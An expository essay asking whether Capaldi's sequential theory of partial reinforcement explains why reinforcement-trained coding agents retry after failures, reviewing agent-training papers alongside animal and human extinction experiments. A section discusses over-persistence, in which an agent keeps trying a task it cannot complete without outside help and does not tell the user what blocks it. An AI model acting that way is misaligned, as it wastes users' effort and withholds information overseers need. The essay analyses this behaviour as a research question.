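# Failed attempts followed by success within an agent's episode: does Capaldi's sequential theory explain why AI agents keep retrying?

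## Retrying inside an episode, and why animal learning might explain it

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in many small steps, using tools, usually a file editor and a command line. Often a test fails, and the agent changes the code and tries again until the test passes. An old result in animal psychology looks related. Animals whose training mixed failures with rewards keep responding for longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. The psychologist E. J. Capaldi explained that persistence with his sequential theory. His explanation might also apply to AI agents, which keep trying too, sometimes on tasks that nobody could finish.

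In an invented but ordinary run, a user reports that a function for counting the days between two dates gives wrong answers around leap years. The agent rewrites the function so that every fourth year is a leap year, and runs the tests. One fails because 1900 was not a leap year. The agent changes the rule to exclude years ending in 00, and now the test for 2000 fails. In its third edit, it counts years divisible by 400 as leap years again. All the tests pass, and the agent submits its work. A grading program then reruns the tests and gives the run a score of 1.

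An *episode* is the run from the instruction to the submission, or until the agent uses up its budget of steps. An *attempt* is one try within the episode that ends in visible feedback, here an edit followed by a test result. This episode has three attempts but only one score.

### The loop and the context

The second and third attempts depend on a fairly simple program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of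 a tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Developers often add a cruder stopping condition as well, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives the example of a maximum number of iterations.

The text that builds up in this way is the *context*, and a failed attempt stays in it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the rule as

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t),$$

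where $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the model wrote, $o_t$ is the observation that came back, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". In the leap-year run, then, the model produces its third edit from a text that contains both wrong rules and both error messages.

The model has only that text to work from. Bolin explains that Codex includes the whole history in every request, so the server doesn't need to store a record of the conversation. But every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and when an episode nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that stands in for it. An error from early in a long episode may therefore remain only in condensed form.

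### One score for the whole episode

Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent works on many tasks, a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually an *outcome reward*, a single number at the end of the episode. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) set the reward to zero for every step before the last. The agent ends the episode with a "submit" command and earns 1 if its final code changes pass the validation tests and 0 if they don't.

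The grader can be strict about the final result while ignoring the failed attempts before it. In *Li²SAO* (2026), for example, the grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the software environment, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. It doesn't depend on how often the agent's own test runs failed along the way.

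The reward can depend on episode length. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with every step beyond a set threshold, so a very long string of failures eventually lowers the reward. Below the threshold, two failed attempts followed by a pass earn the same reward as a pass on the first try.

A recorded training episode in *My FAULT* (2026) shows the same pattern outside coding. The task, in a simulated household, was to put a hot tomato on a side table. The agent tried to heat the tomato twice before it had reached the microwave and once more after closing the microwave's door, and each time the answer was "Nothing happens." It then went on as if the tomato were hot. At step 15 it examined the tomato, found that it was cold, heated it properly and delivered it. The episode took 19 steps and counted as a success. Another episode in the same batch reached the same success in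 eight steps without a single wasted action. An outcome reward on its own gives both the same score. (The method in *My FAULT* adds a separate penalty for the failed steps, precisely because the final outcome leaves them out.)

This scoring matters only during *training*, when the algorithm changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces from a given text. Golubev and colleagues ran ten episodes per problem, compared each episode's score with the average of the ten, and updated all the model's weights accordingly. The same comparison applies to every action in an episode, including retries after a failed tool call. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how much of the credit those retries receive.

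An agent's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so any apparent learning between its first and third attempts comes from the longer context. An agent that repairs a leap-year bug on Tuesday is no better at leap years on Wednesday, unless a developer trains it on that episode.

### Partial reinforcement and extinction

In the first task of *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)*, rats ran down a straight alley from a start box to a goal box twice a day for ten days, with five or six minutes between the two runs. The goal box contained food on roughly half of the runs. Psychologists call each run a trial and write R for a rewarded trial and N for a nonrewarded one. The second trial of day 4 was an N, and the two trials of day 5 were an N and then an R. This gives the sequence N N R, the same pattern as the leap-year episode. The step from a nonrewarded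 trial to a rewarded one is called an *N-R transition*.

Reward on only some of the trials is *partial reinforcement*, and reward on every trial is continuous reinforcement. If the experimenter then permanently stops putting food in the goal box, the rats slow down and eventually mostly stop running. Both this procedure and the resulting decline are called *extinction*. The term is a little misleading. According to the textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction*, nearly all theorists now regard extinction as further learning rather than the loss of what the animal knew, because the response tends to come back for a while after a rest, and an animal that has stopped responding relearns the response faster than it first learned it.

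Rats that found food on only some of their training trials generally keep running longer after the food stops than rats that found it every time. This difference is called the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. It puzzled the psychologists who first saw it, because they expected each reward to strengthen the habit, which should have made the rats with more rewards keep running longer. The puzzle became known as "Humphrey's paradox", after one of the first researchers to report the effect.

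Testing for it requires an acquisition phase with reward followed by an extinction phase without, according to *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017). In one of the experiments modelled in the paper, a rat received food pellets for choosing the correct lever and pressing it ten times. One condition rewarded every correct trial, and the other rewarded half of them. The extinction phase is the actual test, because the food has stopped and the experimenter can measure how long the rat keeps responding without it.

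*Avian Emotions* calls the effect ubiquitous and reports it in many species, including birds. But when the same animal or person goes through both schedules, each with its own signal, some experiments find the effect and others find the reverse. Lowe and colleagues treat that contradiction as the main thing a theory in this field has to explain. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* notes that other researchers have seen the effect in mice on a runway, but two of its own experiments, which controlled for how much reward the mice received per unit of time, did not find it. Any explanation of AI agents' behavior that relies on the effect is subject to the same conditions.

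Capaldi proposed that the animal still remembers the missing food when the next reward arrives, so the memory of nonreward becomes a signal to respond.

### Does a failed attempt work like a nonrewarded trial?

The two cases seem closely parallel. A failed test corresponds to the empty goal box, and the passing test corresponds to the food. The error messages still in the context when an attempt succeeds correspond to the rat's memory of the empty goal box. If both cases involve the same kind of learning, an agent that has gone through thousands of episodes like the leap-year one should have learned to treat a recent failure as a cue to try again, much as the rat learned to run after an empty goal box.

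Three differences between the rat and the agent give reason to doubt this explanation before looking at any data. The rat gets two separate outcomes, nothing and then food, while the training algorithm gets one number for the whole episode, with no separate number for the failed attempt. The rat also learns as it runs, whereas the agent's weights change only after the episode ends. And an empty box gives the rat no hint about how to run differently, but the failed test for 1900 showed the agent almost exactly what was wrong with its rule. An agent might retry simply because error messages are useful, in which case Capaldi's theory would add nothing.

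Some training set-ups come closer to the rat's situation than others. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), each coding episode has exactly two steps: the agent writes a program, sees the failed tests or the error trace, and has one chance to correct it. An episode with a failure followed by a pass is therefore a single N-R transition. *FC-SWE* (2026) scores each try separately, so a failure and a recovery yield the sequence [0, 1], where an ordinary outcome reward yields a single 1. This looks more like the runway, but in the terms used here the tries are two linked episodes rather than two attempts within one, because the code is reset before the second try and each try runs to a complete solution that is graded separately.

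The comparison seems to be new. The nearest published parallel is probably *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which likens changes in language models' reported confidence over a long series of trials to behaviour under variable-ratio schedules, where the reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses. That analogy is looser than one based on N-R transitions, and it concerns reported confidence rather than retrying. The mapping from trials to attempts, and any prediction drawn from it, is therefore a proposal that must be supported with evidence gathered for other purposes.

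### What counts as persistence

In the leap-year run, the agent tried a new rule after each failure. An agent can also run the same command again. Both count as persistence here, because in both the agent keeps working on the task after a failure when it could have stopped. But the difference matters for judging whether the persistence is sensible.

Repeating an action is not always foolish. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, use a small puzzle world to make this exact. A key normally opens a chest four times in five, but in a share $\nu$ of cases the lock has changed, the key will never work, and a hammer will do the job instead. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

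$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu$ at 5%, one failure raises the probability to 21%, a second to 57% and a third to 87%. Switching is the better choice once the probability reaches about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer. A coding agent can be in the same position when a library call fails. The cause may be a typo, an unreliable test or a new version of the library, and one failure isn't enough to tell which.

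Repeating an action unchanged makes more sense when the environment is more random. Golubev and colleagues removed most of the randomness from their training tasks by running each task's tests 50 times and discarding tasks whose results varied. In the remaining tasks, unchanged code that fails a test should fail it every time, so the agent can pass only by changing its plan. Gumaan studies cases in which a model instead repeats the exact call that just failed.

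### What should an agent do when no attempt can succeed?

Suppose the leap-year tests had needed a file on a server that the agent has no permission to reach. The agent might doubt this after the first error message, but not after the fifth, once it had checked the address, the network and its own permissions. No edit to the function could make those tests pass, so it would be more useful to stop and tell the user what is missing. Anthropic describes agents that can pause and return to a human when they meet a blocker. An agent is *over-persistent* if it keeps trying after the feedback it has received shows that it can't complete the task without outside help.

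The corresponding situation for the rat is extinction, in which the food is gone, there is no signal that it is gone, and more running will not bring it back. A partially rewarded rat is slow to stop because its training included many empty goal boxes followed by food on later runs. If failed attempts followed by success have the same effect on an agent, ordinary training on solvable tasks could make it slow to give up on impossible ones, even if nobody ever rewarded a futile attempt. The agent does get clearer evidence than the rat, since "permission denied" is much more explicit than an empty box. It is less clear whether the agent has had any practice in stopping. Golubev and colleagues, for example, removed the tasks that no episode had ever solved from the later stage of training, reasonably judging that these were probably unsolvable.

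## Capaldi's sequential theory and the runway experiments behind it

Capaldi's explanation of why partially rewarded rats persist depends on what a rat remembers when it sets off down the runway. It has four steps:

1. The rat runs, finds the goal box empty and stores a memory of the missing food.
2. Back in the start box for the next trial, the rat retrieves that memory.
3. The rat runs again and finds food. It was remembering nonreward as it ran, so the memory of nonreward becomes a signal for reward, and from then on the same memory tends to make the rat run.
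4. In extinction, every trial leaves another memory of nonreward. The rat has learned to run with that kind of memory in mind, so it keeps running.

A rat that found food on every training trial never reaches step 3, because it has only run while remembering food. After the first extinction trial, it runs while remembering an empty goal box for the first time, and it soon slows down. Psychologists call this loss of a response in unfamiliar conditions *generalization decrement*.

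In *The sequential view*, Capaldi (1994) contrasts this with Clark Hull's 1943 theory, in which training schedules could differ only in how strong a habit they produced. For Capaldi, rats on different schedules learn different things, so a rat given fewer rewards can keep running longer after rewards stop than a rat given more.

### The alternating runway

The N-R transition was already central to an older theory, the Hull-Sheffield hypothesis, which Hull described in a seminar at Yale in 1941. It held that every trial leaves a short-lived trace in the animal, perhaps food particles in the mouth after a reward and a feeling of frustration after an empty goal box. If the next trial starts before the trace fades and ends in food, the trace becomes associated with running.

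Tyler, Wortz and Bitterman (1953) produced mixed evidence for this idea. They gave rats food on every other runway trial, with about 30 seconds between trials. Nothing in the runway showed a rat which kind of trial it was on. With training, the rats still came to run faster on the trials that ended in food, which they could do only by using the outcome of the previous trial. Capaldi calls this *pattern running*, and it takes a while to appear. According to Jobe (1976), in *Effect of Reward Magnitude, Nonreward Confinement Duration, and Reinstatement of Retrieval Cues*, rats early in training typically do the opposite and run faster after a reward. At first they slow down after finding the goal box empty, and they have to learn that food comes on the next trial.

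The trace theory explains pattern running well. But Tyler and colleagues also trained rats on an irregular schedule, with food on half the trials, and those rats kept running longer in extinction than the rats trained on strict alternation. Alternation contained more N-R transitions, so if only the number of transitions mattered, the alternation rats should have kept running longer.

The theory also had trouble explaining why several laboratories found the partial reinforcement extinction effect with long gaps between trials, after which any trace should have faded. By about 1960 most theorists had given up on explanations in which something carried over from one trial to the next. Capaldi kept the N-R transition and replaced the trace with a memory, which could last much longer.

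### N-length

To explain the irregular schedule, Capaldi also assumed that a rat can remember, within limits, how many nonrewards in a row it has just had, and that the memory of each number can separately become a signal for reward. He called the number of nonrewarded trials in a row before a rewarded one the *N-length*. The sequence N R has an N-length of one, and N N R has an N-length of two. The leap-year episode, with two failed attempts before the pass, would also have an N-length of two.

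Extinction is then a very long N-length. After fifteen empty goal boxes in a row, the rat has a memory it never had in training, but this memory is more similar to the memory of three nonrewards than to the memory of one. A rat that once found food after three nonrewards therefore has more reason to keep running than a rat that found food only after one.

The amount of training complicates this. Suppose two rats get twelve trials each, six of them with food. The rat on strict alternation has six N-R transitions, all with an N-length of one. The other rat's trials are N R N N R R N N N R R R, which gives it only three transitions, with N-lengths of one, two and three. After so few trials the alternating rat should persist longer, because it has found food six times with the same memory, while the other rat has found food only once with each of three memories. After hundreds of trials all of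 these associations are close to their maximum strength. Persistence then depends on how closely the trained memories resemble those of extinction, which favors the irregular schedule. Capaldi cites several of his own experiments in which alternation produced more persistence after limited training and the irregular schedule produced more after longer training.

Rats seem to remember more than the last outcome. In an experiment by Capaldi and Verry (1981), rats received two series of five trials in an unpredictable order, one with food only on the first trial (R N N N N) and the other with food only on the last (N N N N R). The trials were about 30 seconds apart and the series 15 to 20 minutes apart. The rats ran fast on the first trial of both series, since they couldn't yet know which one they were in. When the first trial brought food, they came to run slowly on the remaining four. When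 it didn't, they ran faster and faster from the second trial to the fifth. By the third trial the most recent outcome was nonreward in both series, so the rats must have remembered further back. Experience of nonreward followed by reward also doesn't make rats run fast regardless of what came before. These rats had that experience throughout training, and they still slowed down when they could tell from earlier outcomes that no food was coming.

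Bacon (1962) rewarded rats with food on 30, 50, 70 or 100% of trials, over 10, 30, 100 or 300 trials. Persistence increased with lower percentages of reward and with more training. Capaldi regards these results as in complete agreement with the N-length account.

This agreement doesn't single out N-length as the cause. Morris and Capaldi (1979) point out in *Extinction responding following partial reinforcement* that lowering the percentage of reward leads to fewer rewarded trials, more nonrewarded trials and longer N-lengths at the same time. Other experiments separated some of these factors. For example, when a schedule with a higher percentage of reward contained the longer N-lengths, it produced greater persistence.

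Morris and Capaldi then kept N-length constant and varied the number of rewards. All 40 rats began each day with a small reward followed by a nonreward or, on alternate days, two of each. They then had either one or three rewarded trials, with either one or twenty food pellets per trial. After 18 days of training, rats given three rewards after each run of nonrewards gave up sooner than rats given one. The difference was clear with large rewards but not reliable with small ones.

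Morris and Capaldi explained this by the rat's expectations. More and larger rewards lead the rat to expect more food, so each empty goal box falls further short and inhibits running more. Easy successes can therefore work against the effect of N-R transitions. Counting how often failure led to success would not be enough to predict a rat's persistence, and there is no reason to think it would be enough to predict an agent's.

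### Food between the trials

These experiments all compare schedules, which differ in many ways. Capaldi, Hart and Stanley (1963) tested the memory more directly by trying to replace it before the rat's next run. Between some trials, they placed the rat in the goal box with food, so it ate without having run. Psychologists call this an *intertrial reinforcement*.

Pratt and Halpern's *The effect of extended acquisition upon the replacement capacity of intertrial reinforcement* describes a design in which all the rats had 30 training trials and then 20 extinction trials. One group found food on every run. Two other groups found food on half of their runs and also received the extra feedings, one group after a nonrewarded trial and before a rewarded one, and the other after a rewarded trial and before a nonrewarded one.

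When the extra food came between a nonrewarded trial and a rewarded one, the effect of partial reinforcement disappeared, and the rats stopped running about as quickly as those that had found food every time. When it came between a rewarded trial and a nonrewarded one, they persisted as partially rewarded rats usually do. In Capaldi's terms, a rat fed just before a rewarded trial started running with a memory of food, so the memory of nonreward was absent when it was rewarded for running.

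This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because both partial groups ran the same 50% schedule and both received extra food, so the timing of that food made the difference. N-length also fits the finding that the later the extra feeding came in a string of several nonrewarded trials, the faster the rats stopped running afterward. A feeding after the first of three nonrewards still leaves two in a row before the reward, but a feeding after the third leaves none.

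Capaldi and Spivey (1963) repeated the procedure but gave the extra food in a goal box that differed in brightness from the runway's. The food then did little to reduce the rats' persistence. Capaldi inferred that a rat retrieves a memory to the extent that its surroundings resemble those in which it stored the memory. The feeding left a memory of food tied to the other box. Back in the runway, the rat remembered the empty goal box again, and the next reward could turn that memory into a signal to run.

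An agent's context has no exact counterpart to this replacement, because a later success doesn't remove an earlier error message.

In later experiments, Black and Spence (1965) and Spence, Platt and Matsumoto (1965) found that the feeding procedure removed the persistence only after about 30 training trials or fewer. With 70 or more, the rats persisted despite the extra food. One explanation is that a different process, frustration, takes over as training continues. Capaldi favours the other explanation, that rats gradually learn to tell a hand-delivered meal from a proper run, so the meal no longer replaces the memory.

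Pratt and Halpern tested whether repeated feedings alone would make the procedure ineffective. They trained 48 rats for 72 trials and gave half of them extra food between rewarded and nonrewarded trials, where it shouldn't disturb the learning. In extinction, half the rats from each training condition were fed after every second trial. If the feedings still replaced the memory of nonreward, they should have kept a long run of nonrewards from building up, and the rats should have kept running for longer. Rats used to the feedings did run faster in extinction when the feedings continued, so repetition alone had not made the food ineffective.

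But Pratt and Halpern noted that a meal straight after a rewarded trial may have seemed like more of the same reward. If so, the rats had no chance to learn the distinction, and the test provides little evidence about it. The results were also hard to interpret because rats that received extra food for the first time in extinction lingered near the start box, apparently looking for more, which slowed their runs.

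### The dispute over 24 hours

If a memory of nonreward explains persistence when trials are far apart, rats should be able to use that memory after a long gap. Capaldi and Stanley (1963) reported pattern running with 20 minutes between trials, and Capaldi and Spivey (1964) reported it with 24 hours. With a 24-hour gap, a rat that runs fast because the last trial was unrewarded must remember the previous day's outcome.

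Surridge and Amsel (1965) could not reproduce the 24-hour result. Capaldi and Lynch (1966) replied in *Patterning at 24-hour ITI* that the discrepancy was "more apparent than real". As Jobe recounts, they pointed to how long a rat was shut in the empty goal box. They found pattern running with 120 seconds of confinement but not with 30 seconds, which was roughly what Surridge and Amsel had used. Surridge and Amsel then tried 120 seconds in 1968 and still found no pattern running. Amsel, Hug and Surridge found none in 1969 either. In both of those experiments, the start box was grey and the goal box had black and white stripes. By Capaldi's rule about surroundings, a rat in the grey start box would only weakly retrieve the memory of what had happened in the striped goal box.

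Jobe tested the whole explanation in one experiment, with one trial a day for 136 days. Each of four groups had ten rats:

| Food on rewarded trials | Time shut in the empty goal box | Runway and goal box | Pattern running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 pellets | 120 seconds | Grey throughout | Yes |
| 22 pellets | 30 seconds | Grey throughout | No |
| 2 pellets | 120 seconds | Grey throughout | No |
| 22 pellets | 120 seconds | Grey runway, striped goal box | No |

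Only the rats with a large reward, a long confinement and a uniform runway learned the pattern, as Jobe had predicted. Even these rats took more than a hundred days to show a reliable difference in overall running speed. So the earlier failures don't show that rats forget within a day, although rats use the memory only under narrow conditions.

The time between trials can affect retrieval. Capaldi, Leonard and Ksir (1968) alternated training sessions with extinction sessions. Rats in such experiments sometimes give up faster with each new extinction session and sometimes don't, which earlier researchers had attributed to whether the trials were close together or far apart. Capaldi and his colleagues found that it depended instead on whether the gap between an extinction session and the next training session matched the gap between trials. The rats learned to give up faster only when the gaps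 differed. On Capaldi's reading, a matching gap brought back the memory of nonreward at the start of retraining, where food could turn it into a signal to run. A memory stored at a long interval even came back better after a long gap than after a short one, which is hard to explain by simple forgetting.

This settles the dispute about pattern running reasonably well, but not the question of persistence after widely spaced trials. In *The effect of long N-ITR intervals upon the PRE*, Arnold and Shanab repeated the extra-food procedure with 42 rats that ran once a day for 19 days. They gave the food 2 or 24 hours after selected trials. Capaldi's theory implies that food between a nonrewarded and a rewarded trial should still replace the memory of nonreward and reduce persistence. But the partially rewarded rats persisted whether the extra food followed nonreward or reward, and all of them outlasted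 the rats that had found food on every run. Arnold and Shanab suggested that the after-effects of nonreward don't last nearly as long as Capaldi claimed. They acknowledged that his theory could still hold if the long delay made it easier for the rats to tell a feeding from a run.

This result is harder for Capaldi's theory to explain when compared with Jobe's experiment, where 30 seconds in the empty goal box was too short to produce pattern running with 24 hours between trials. Arnold and Shanab confined their rats for only 15 seconds, so the rats should have had very little usable memory of the previous day's nonreward. Yet their running speed hardly fell over 24 extinction trials. Either persistence needs a much weaker memory than pattern running does, or something else kept the rats running.

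### Frustration theory

The main candidate for that something else was Abram Amsel's 1958 frustration theory. Amsel proposed that a rat that expects food has an emotional reaction, frustration, when it finds none. After a few such trials, the runway itself makes the rat anticipate frustration. At first this interferes with running. But on a partial schedule the rat often runs while anticipating frustration and then finds food, so the anticipation becomes a cue to keep running. That cue is present on every trial in extinction.

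In both theories, nonreward produces an internal cue, reward attaches that cue to running, and rats that always found food haven't learned this connection when extinction begins. In Capaldi's theory the cue is a memory of earlier trials, whereas in Amsel's frustration theory the surroundings evoke it during the current trial. Frustration theory can easily explain results from trials a day apart, because the sight of the runway evokes the cue even if the rat doesn't remember yesterday's outcome.

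Partially rewarded rats run faster than consistently rewarded ones in the first part of the runway and slower near the goal. Frustration theory also explains this pattern, since an emotion that adds vigour at the start and causes conflict close to where the rat was disappointed would produce it. Capaldi concedes that his own theory does not explain it.

Capaldi's best evidence against frustration theory comes from the order of rewards. Leonard (1969) and Capaldi and Capaldi (1970) used repeating sequences of three trials, with a small reward (S), a large reward (L) and no reward (N). One group had S N L and another had L N S. Both received the same total amount of food and the same number of nonrewards, but rats that found the large reward after nonreward persisted longer. Capaldi's theory predicts this because a larger reward makes the memory that precedes it a stronger signal. He argues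 that frustration theory cannot explain the result, because the total reward was equal.

Rats also persist longer when a delayed reward, a small reward or a shock comes before a better outcome than when it doesn't. Capaldi's explanation is that memories of these poorer outcomes resemble the memory of nonreward, so training with one carries over to the other. Jobe lists the Capaldis' experiment among those that found sequence effects with trials as much as 24 hours apart. Such effects count against the idea that memory matters only when trials are close together.

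The theories drew closer over time. Amsel and others added a between-trial mechanism to explain pattern running in infant rats, and Capaldi adopted some assumptions from frustration theory. Capaldi writes that no available theory explains all of the data. His list of what frustration theory can't explain is not neutral, because he was comparing that theory with his own. Experiments since 2014 have produced further results that contradict his theory.

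The order experiments are the most useful part of this dispute for the comparison with AI agents. An agent has no obvious equivalent of frustration, but its context records what just happened. If sequence alone can change persistence when the total reward is equal, Capaldi's theory could apply to an agent.

### Success and failure at a keyboard

Ronald Miller, who wrote his dissertation under Capaldi, reported in *An analysis of sequential variables in Pavlovian conditioning* that N-length and N-R transitions also matter in Pavlovian conditioning, in which the reward doesn't depend on what the animal does. He later applied the theory to people using computers. In *An Analysis of Error Rate as a Predictor of User Persistence*, Miller, Terry and colleagues treated success at a task as reward, failure as nonreward, and repeated attempts despite failure as resistance to extinction. They asked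 whether the order of a user's errors predicts persistence better than the error rate does.

In their first experiment, 96 students guessed whether a circle or a square would appear next on a screen. Some saw the same shape throughout training. The others saw both shapes equally often, either in strict alternation, in runs of up to two, or in runs of up to four. For the next 20 trials, the screen showed only the shape that had not come first in training, and the experimenters counted wrong guesses. With 10 or 30 training trials, students who had seen the longest runs made the most errors, followed by those with runs of up to two, those with alternation and those who had seen only one shape. N-length would give the same order.

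Guessing shapes is very different from persisting at a task, though. Guessing "circle" again takes a student little effort, and a student who has already seen four squares in a row has good reason not to treat a fifth as a sign of change. This reasoning resembles an older rival theory, which *Resistance to Extinction* attributes to Mowrer and Jones, that extinction depends on how easily the animal can tell that conditions have changed.

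Another experiment more closely resembled the runway experiments. Students judged online whether words from an African language matched English words, and the program gave them rigged feedback. One group was told it was correct every time, one was told "incorrect" and "correct" alternately, and one was told "incorrect" four times and then "correct" four times. After 8 or 40 of these trials, the program marked every answer incorrect until the student quit or reached 100 attempts.

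The students who had met four failures in a row persisted longest. Those whose successes and failures alternated did not differ reliably from those who had always been right. The comparison between the two mixed schedules is the informative one because both had a 50% success rate. The students who had always been right also had a practical reason to quit early. The experimenters had said that extra course credit would depend on the percentage of correct answers, and each further error would lower a perfect score more than a 50% score.

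The effect of training did not fit the theory. As Miller and colleagues describe it, alternation should produce more persistence than long strings of failure after little training, but less after more training. They found no reliable sign of this reversal, and longer training reduced persistence in every group. The results also call for some caution, because the paper reports 40 participants but its statistical tests imply about 91.

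The experiment most like an agent's work used Microsoft Word. Twenty students did either an easy task, opening and closing menus, or a moderately hard one, changing the paper size from letter to legal without the help function. The experimenters interrupted half of them before they finished. Everyone then tried to turn text upside down using only the ordinary menus, which was impossible, while a hidden program counted mouse clicks until they gave up. After the easy task, interrupted students clicked more than those allowed to finish, but after the harder task they clicked less. This interaction between difficulty and interruption was statistically significant, but the follow-up comparisons between groups were only marginally significant, with an average of five students per condition.

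Miller and colleagues treated the interruption as a way of giving people less training, and interpreted that way, the results match the theory. But the interruption also prevented students from succeeding, because the experimenters stopped them on the harder task after they had found the right menu but before they could change the paper size. Only the uninterrupted students went on to succeed after their failed searches. This difference makes the result more relevant to N-R transitions, but the experimenters did not control how many failures each student had, and a student who had just solved one Word problem may have felt more confident about the next.

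## Later animal experiments that test the theory

In Capaldi's theory, rats keep track of trials, but in a theory that C. R. Gallistel and J. Gibbon published in 2000, animals keep track of time. The animals estimate how much reward arrives per minute and stop responding when the recent rate has clearly fallen below the old one. *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2025) uses this theory as its example of one of the two views that have dominated research on Pavlovian conditioning. In the other view, animals form associations between events that occur close together.

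### Time or trials?

Gallistel (2012), in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective*, objects to treating nonreward as an event. If food arrives at random moments, there is no particular moment at which it fails to arrive, so the animal has nothing to store. The objection is weaker for a runway, where the rat reaches the goal box and finds it empty. But it leads Gallistel to propose instead that an animal in extinction persists until it detects that rewards have stopped, which is harder if rewards were rare to begin with.

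If a rat found food on half of its training trials and the reward rate hasn't changed, the chance of five trials in a row without food is about 3%. If it found food on a fifth of them, the chance is about 33%. If it found food every time, a single empty goal box is enough to show that the rate has changed.

Gallistel compares two descriptions of what the animal has seen. In the first, the probability of reward has stayed the same, so the description needs only one number. In the second, the probability changed at some point, so the description needs three: the old probability, the new one and the time of the change. The second description can always fit the past at least as well as the first, so an ideal animal should accept it only if the better fit outweighs the added complexity.

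This reasoning leads to a simple approximate rule. If an animal expects reward with probability $p$ on each trial, then after $n$ unrewarded trials it has missed $np$ expected rewards. If it stops after missing some fixed number $m$, then

$$n = \frac{m}{p}.$$

Gallistel reproduces pigeon data that fit the rule well. The birds had learned to peck a key that signaled food, on schedules that ranged from food on every trial to one trial in ten. The number of trials before they stopped pecking rose in proportion as the schedule rewarded fewer trials, while the number of missed rewards stayed about the same. The rule depends only on the proportion of rewarded trials, not their order, so N-R transitions play no part in it.

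The argument works whether the animal counts missed rewards by trials or by time, so later experiments tried to separate the two. Chan and Harris (2019), in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, compared a 10-second signal that brought food on a third of its presentations with a 30-second signal that brought food every time. Both gave rats one reward per 30 seconds of signal. Rats took about three times as many trials to begin losing their response to the 10-second signal. They took about five times as many when the 10-second signal was rewarded 20% of the time and compared with a 50-second signal that was always rewarded. Both results match the prediction of $n = m/p$.

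Chan and Harris interpret these results as support for the view that rats count trials. But if the signals were as long in extinction as in training, the ratios alone would not show that rats count trials rather than seconds of signal. Thirty seconds of signal is one presentation of the long signal or three of the short one, so a rat that counted seconds would also need three times as many extinction trials with the short signal.

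A more direct test comes from Chan's thesis, *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*. Giving partially rewarded rats more extinction trials removed their extra persistence, but giving them the same number of longer trials did not. If rats only added up the time without food, both changes should have had the same effect. Bouton, Woods and Todd also found that extinction in rats depended on trials rather than accumulated time (*Separation of time-based and trial-based accounts of the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, 2014).

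Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, varied the amount of food instead. One signal brought one pellet per trial and another brought two. The second gave food at twice the rate, but the rats showed no reliable difference in how quickly they stopped responding to the two signals. In the same experiments, a signal that brought food on half of its trials produced more persistence than one that brought food on every trial.

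Time still seems to matter when an animal first learns what a signal means. In *Information, certainty, and learning*, Harris and Gallistel confirmed in rats that the speed of learning depends on a ratio, roughly the animal's usual wait for food divided by its wait once the signal has started. But *Acquisition and Extinction in Autoshaping* found that although Gallistel and Gibbon's model captured the general form of the relationships, its detailed predictions differed substantially from the data.

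The evidence on extinction in rats favors explanations based on trials, but this gives Capaldi's theory only limited support. A rat that finds food on 33% of trials has two nonrewards for every reward, and a rat that finds it on 20% has four, so leaner schedules also tend to have longer N-lengths. Chan and Harris's results therefore fit Capaldi's theory, but they would fit equally well if rats only counted missed rewards.

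### Two signals in the same animal

In Capaldi's theory, a memory of nonreward makes the animal respond on the next trial. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found a problem with this in 1999, described in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024). Within a session, he mixed trials whose signal always brought reward with trials whose signal only sometimes did. An animal will then often receive a reward for responding to a reliable signal just after an unreliable one has brought nothing. The theory therefore predicts that the memory of nonreward will come to support responding to both kinds of signal, and that both responses will persist equally in extinction. But Rescorla's pigeons persisted longer with the unreliable signals.

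Harris and colleagues similarly found that rats' persistence depended on which stimulus had been present when food failed to arrive. One signal was a stimulus, A, and the other was A together with a second stimulus, X. When only the combination was partially rewarded, rats persisted longer with the combination than with A alone. When only A was partially rewarded, they persisted equally with both, presumably because A was also part of the combination.

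Capaldi's theory can accommodate this if animals store separate memories for different signals, much as he thought they did for different surroundings. But this makes the theory narrower, because a recent failure would then encourage an animal to continue only when its current situation was similar enough to the one in which failure had led to success.

Seitz and colleagues proposed instead that each unrewarded response strengthens a separate tendency not to respond, quickly at first and then more slowly. After partial reinforcement, this tendency is already fairly strong, so each extinction trial adds little to it. After continuous reinforcement, it starts from zero and grows quickly, so responding drops sooner.

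Seitz and colleagues tested four pigeons that pecked a key on a screen when they saw colored rectangles. Two colors brought food on a quarter of trials. For one of these colors, the researchers removed the key on unrewarded trials, so the birds saw the color and got no food but couldn't peck. In extinction, when food stopped altogether, the birds persisted with the color whose key had always been present. With the other, they stopped about as quickly as with a color that had always brought food. Capaldi's theory predicts persistence with both colors, because the birds experienced nonreward followed by reward with both.

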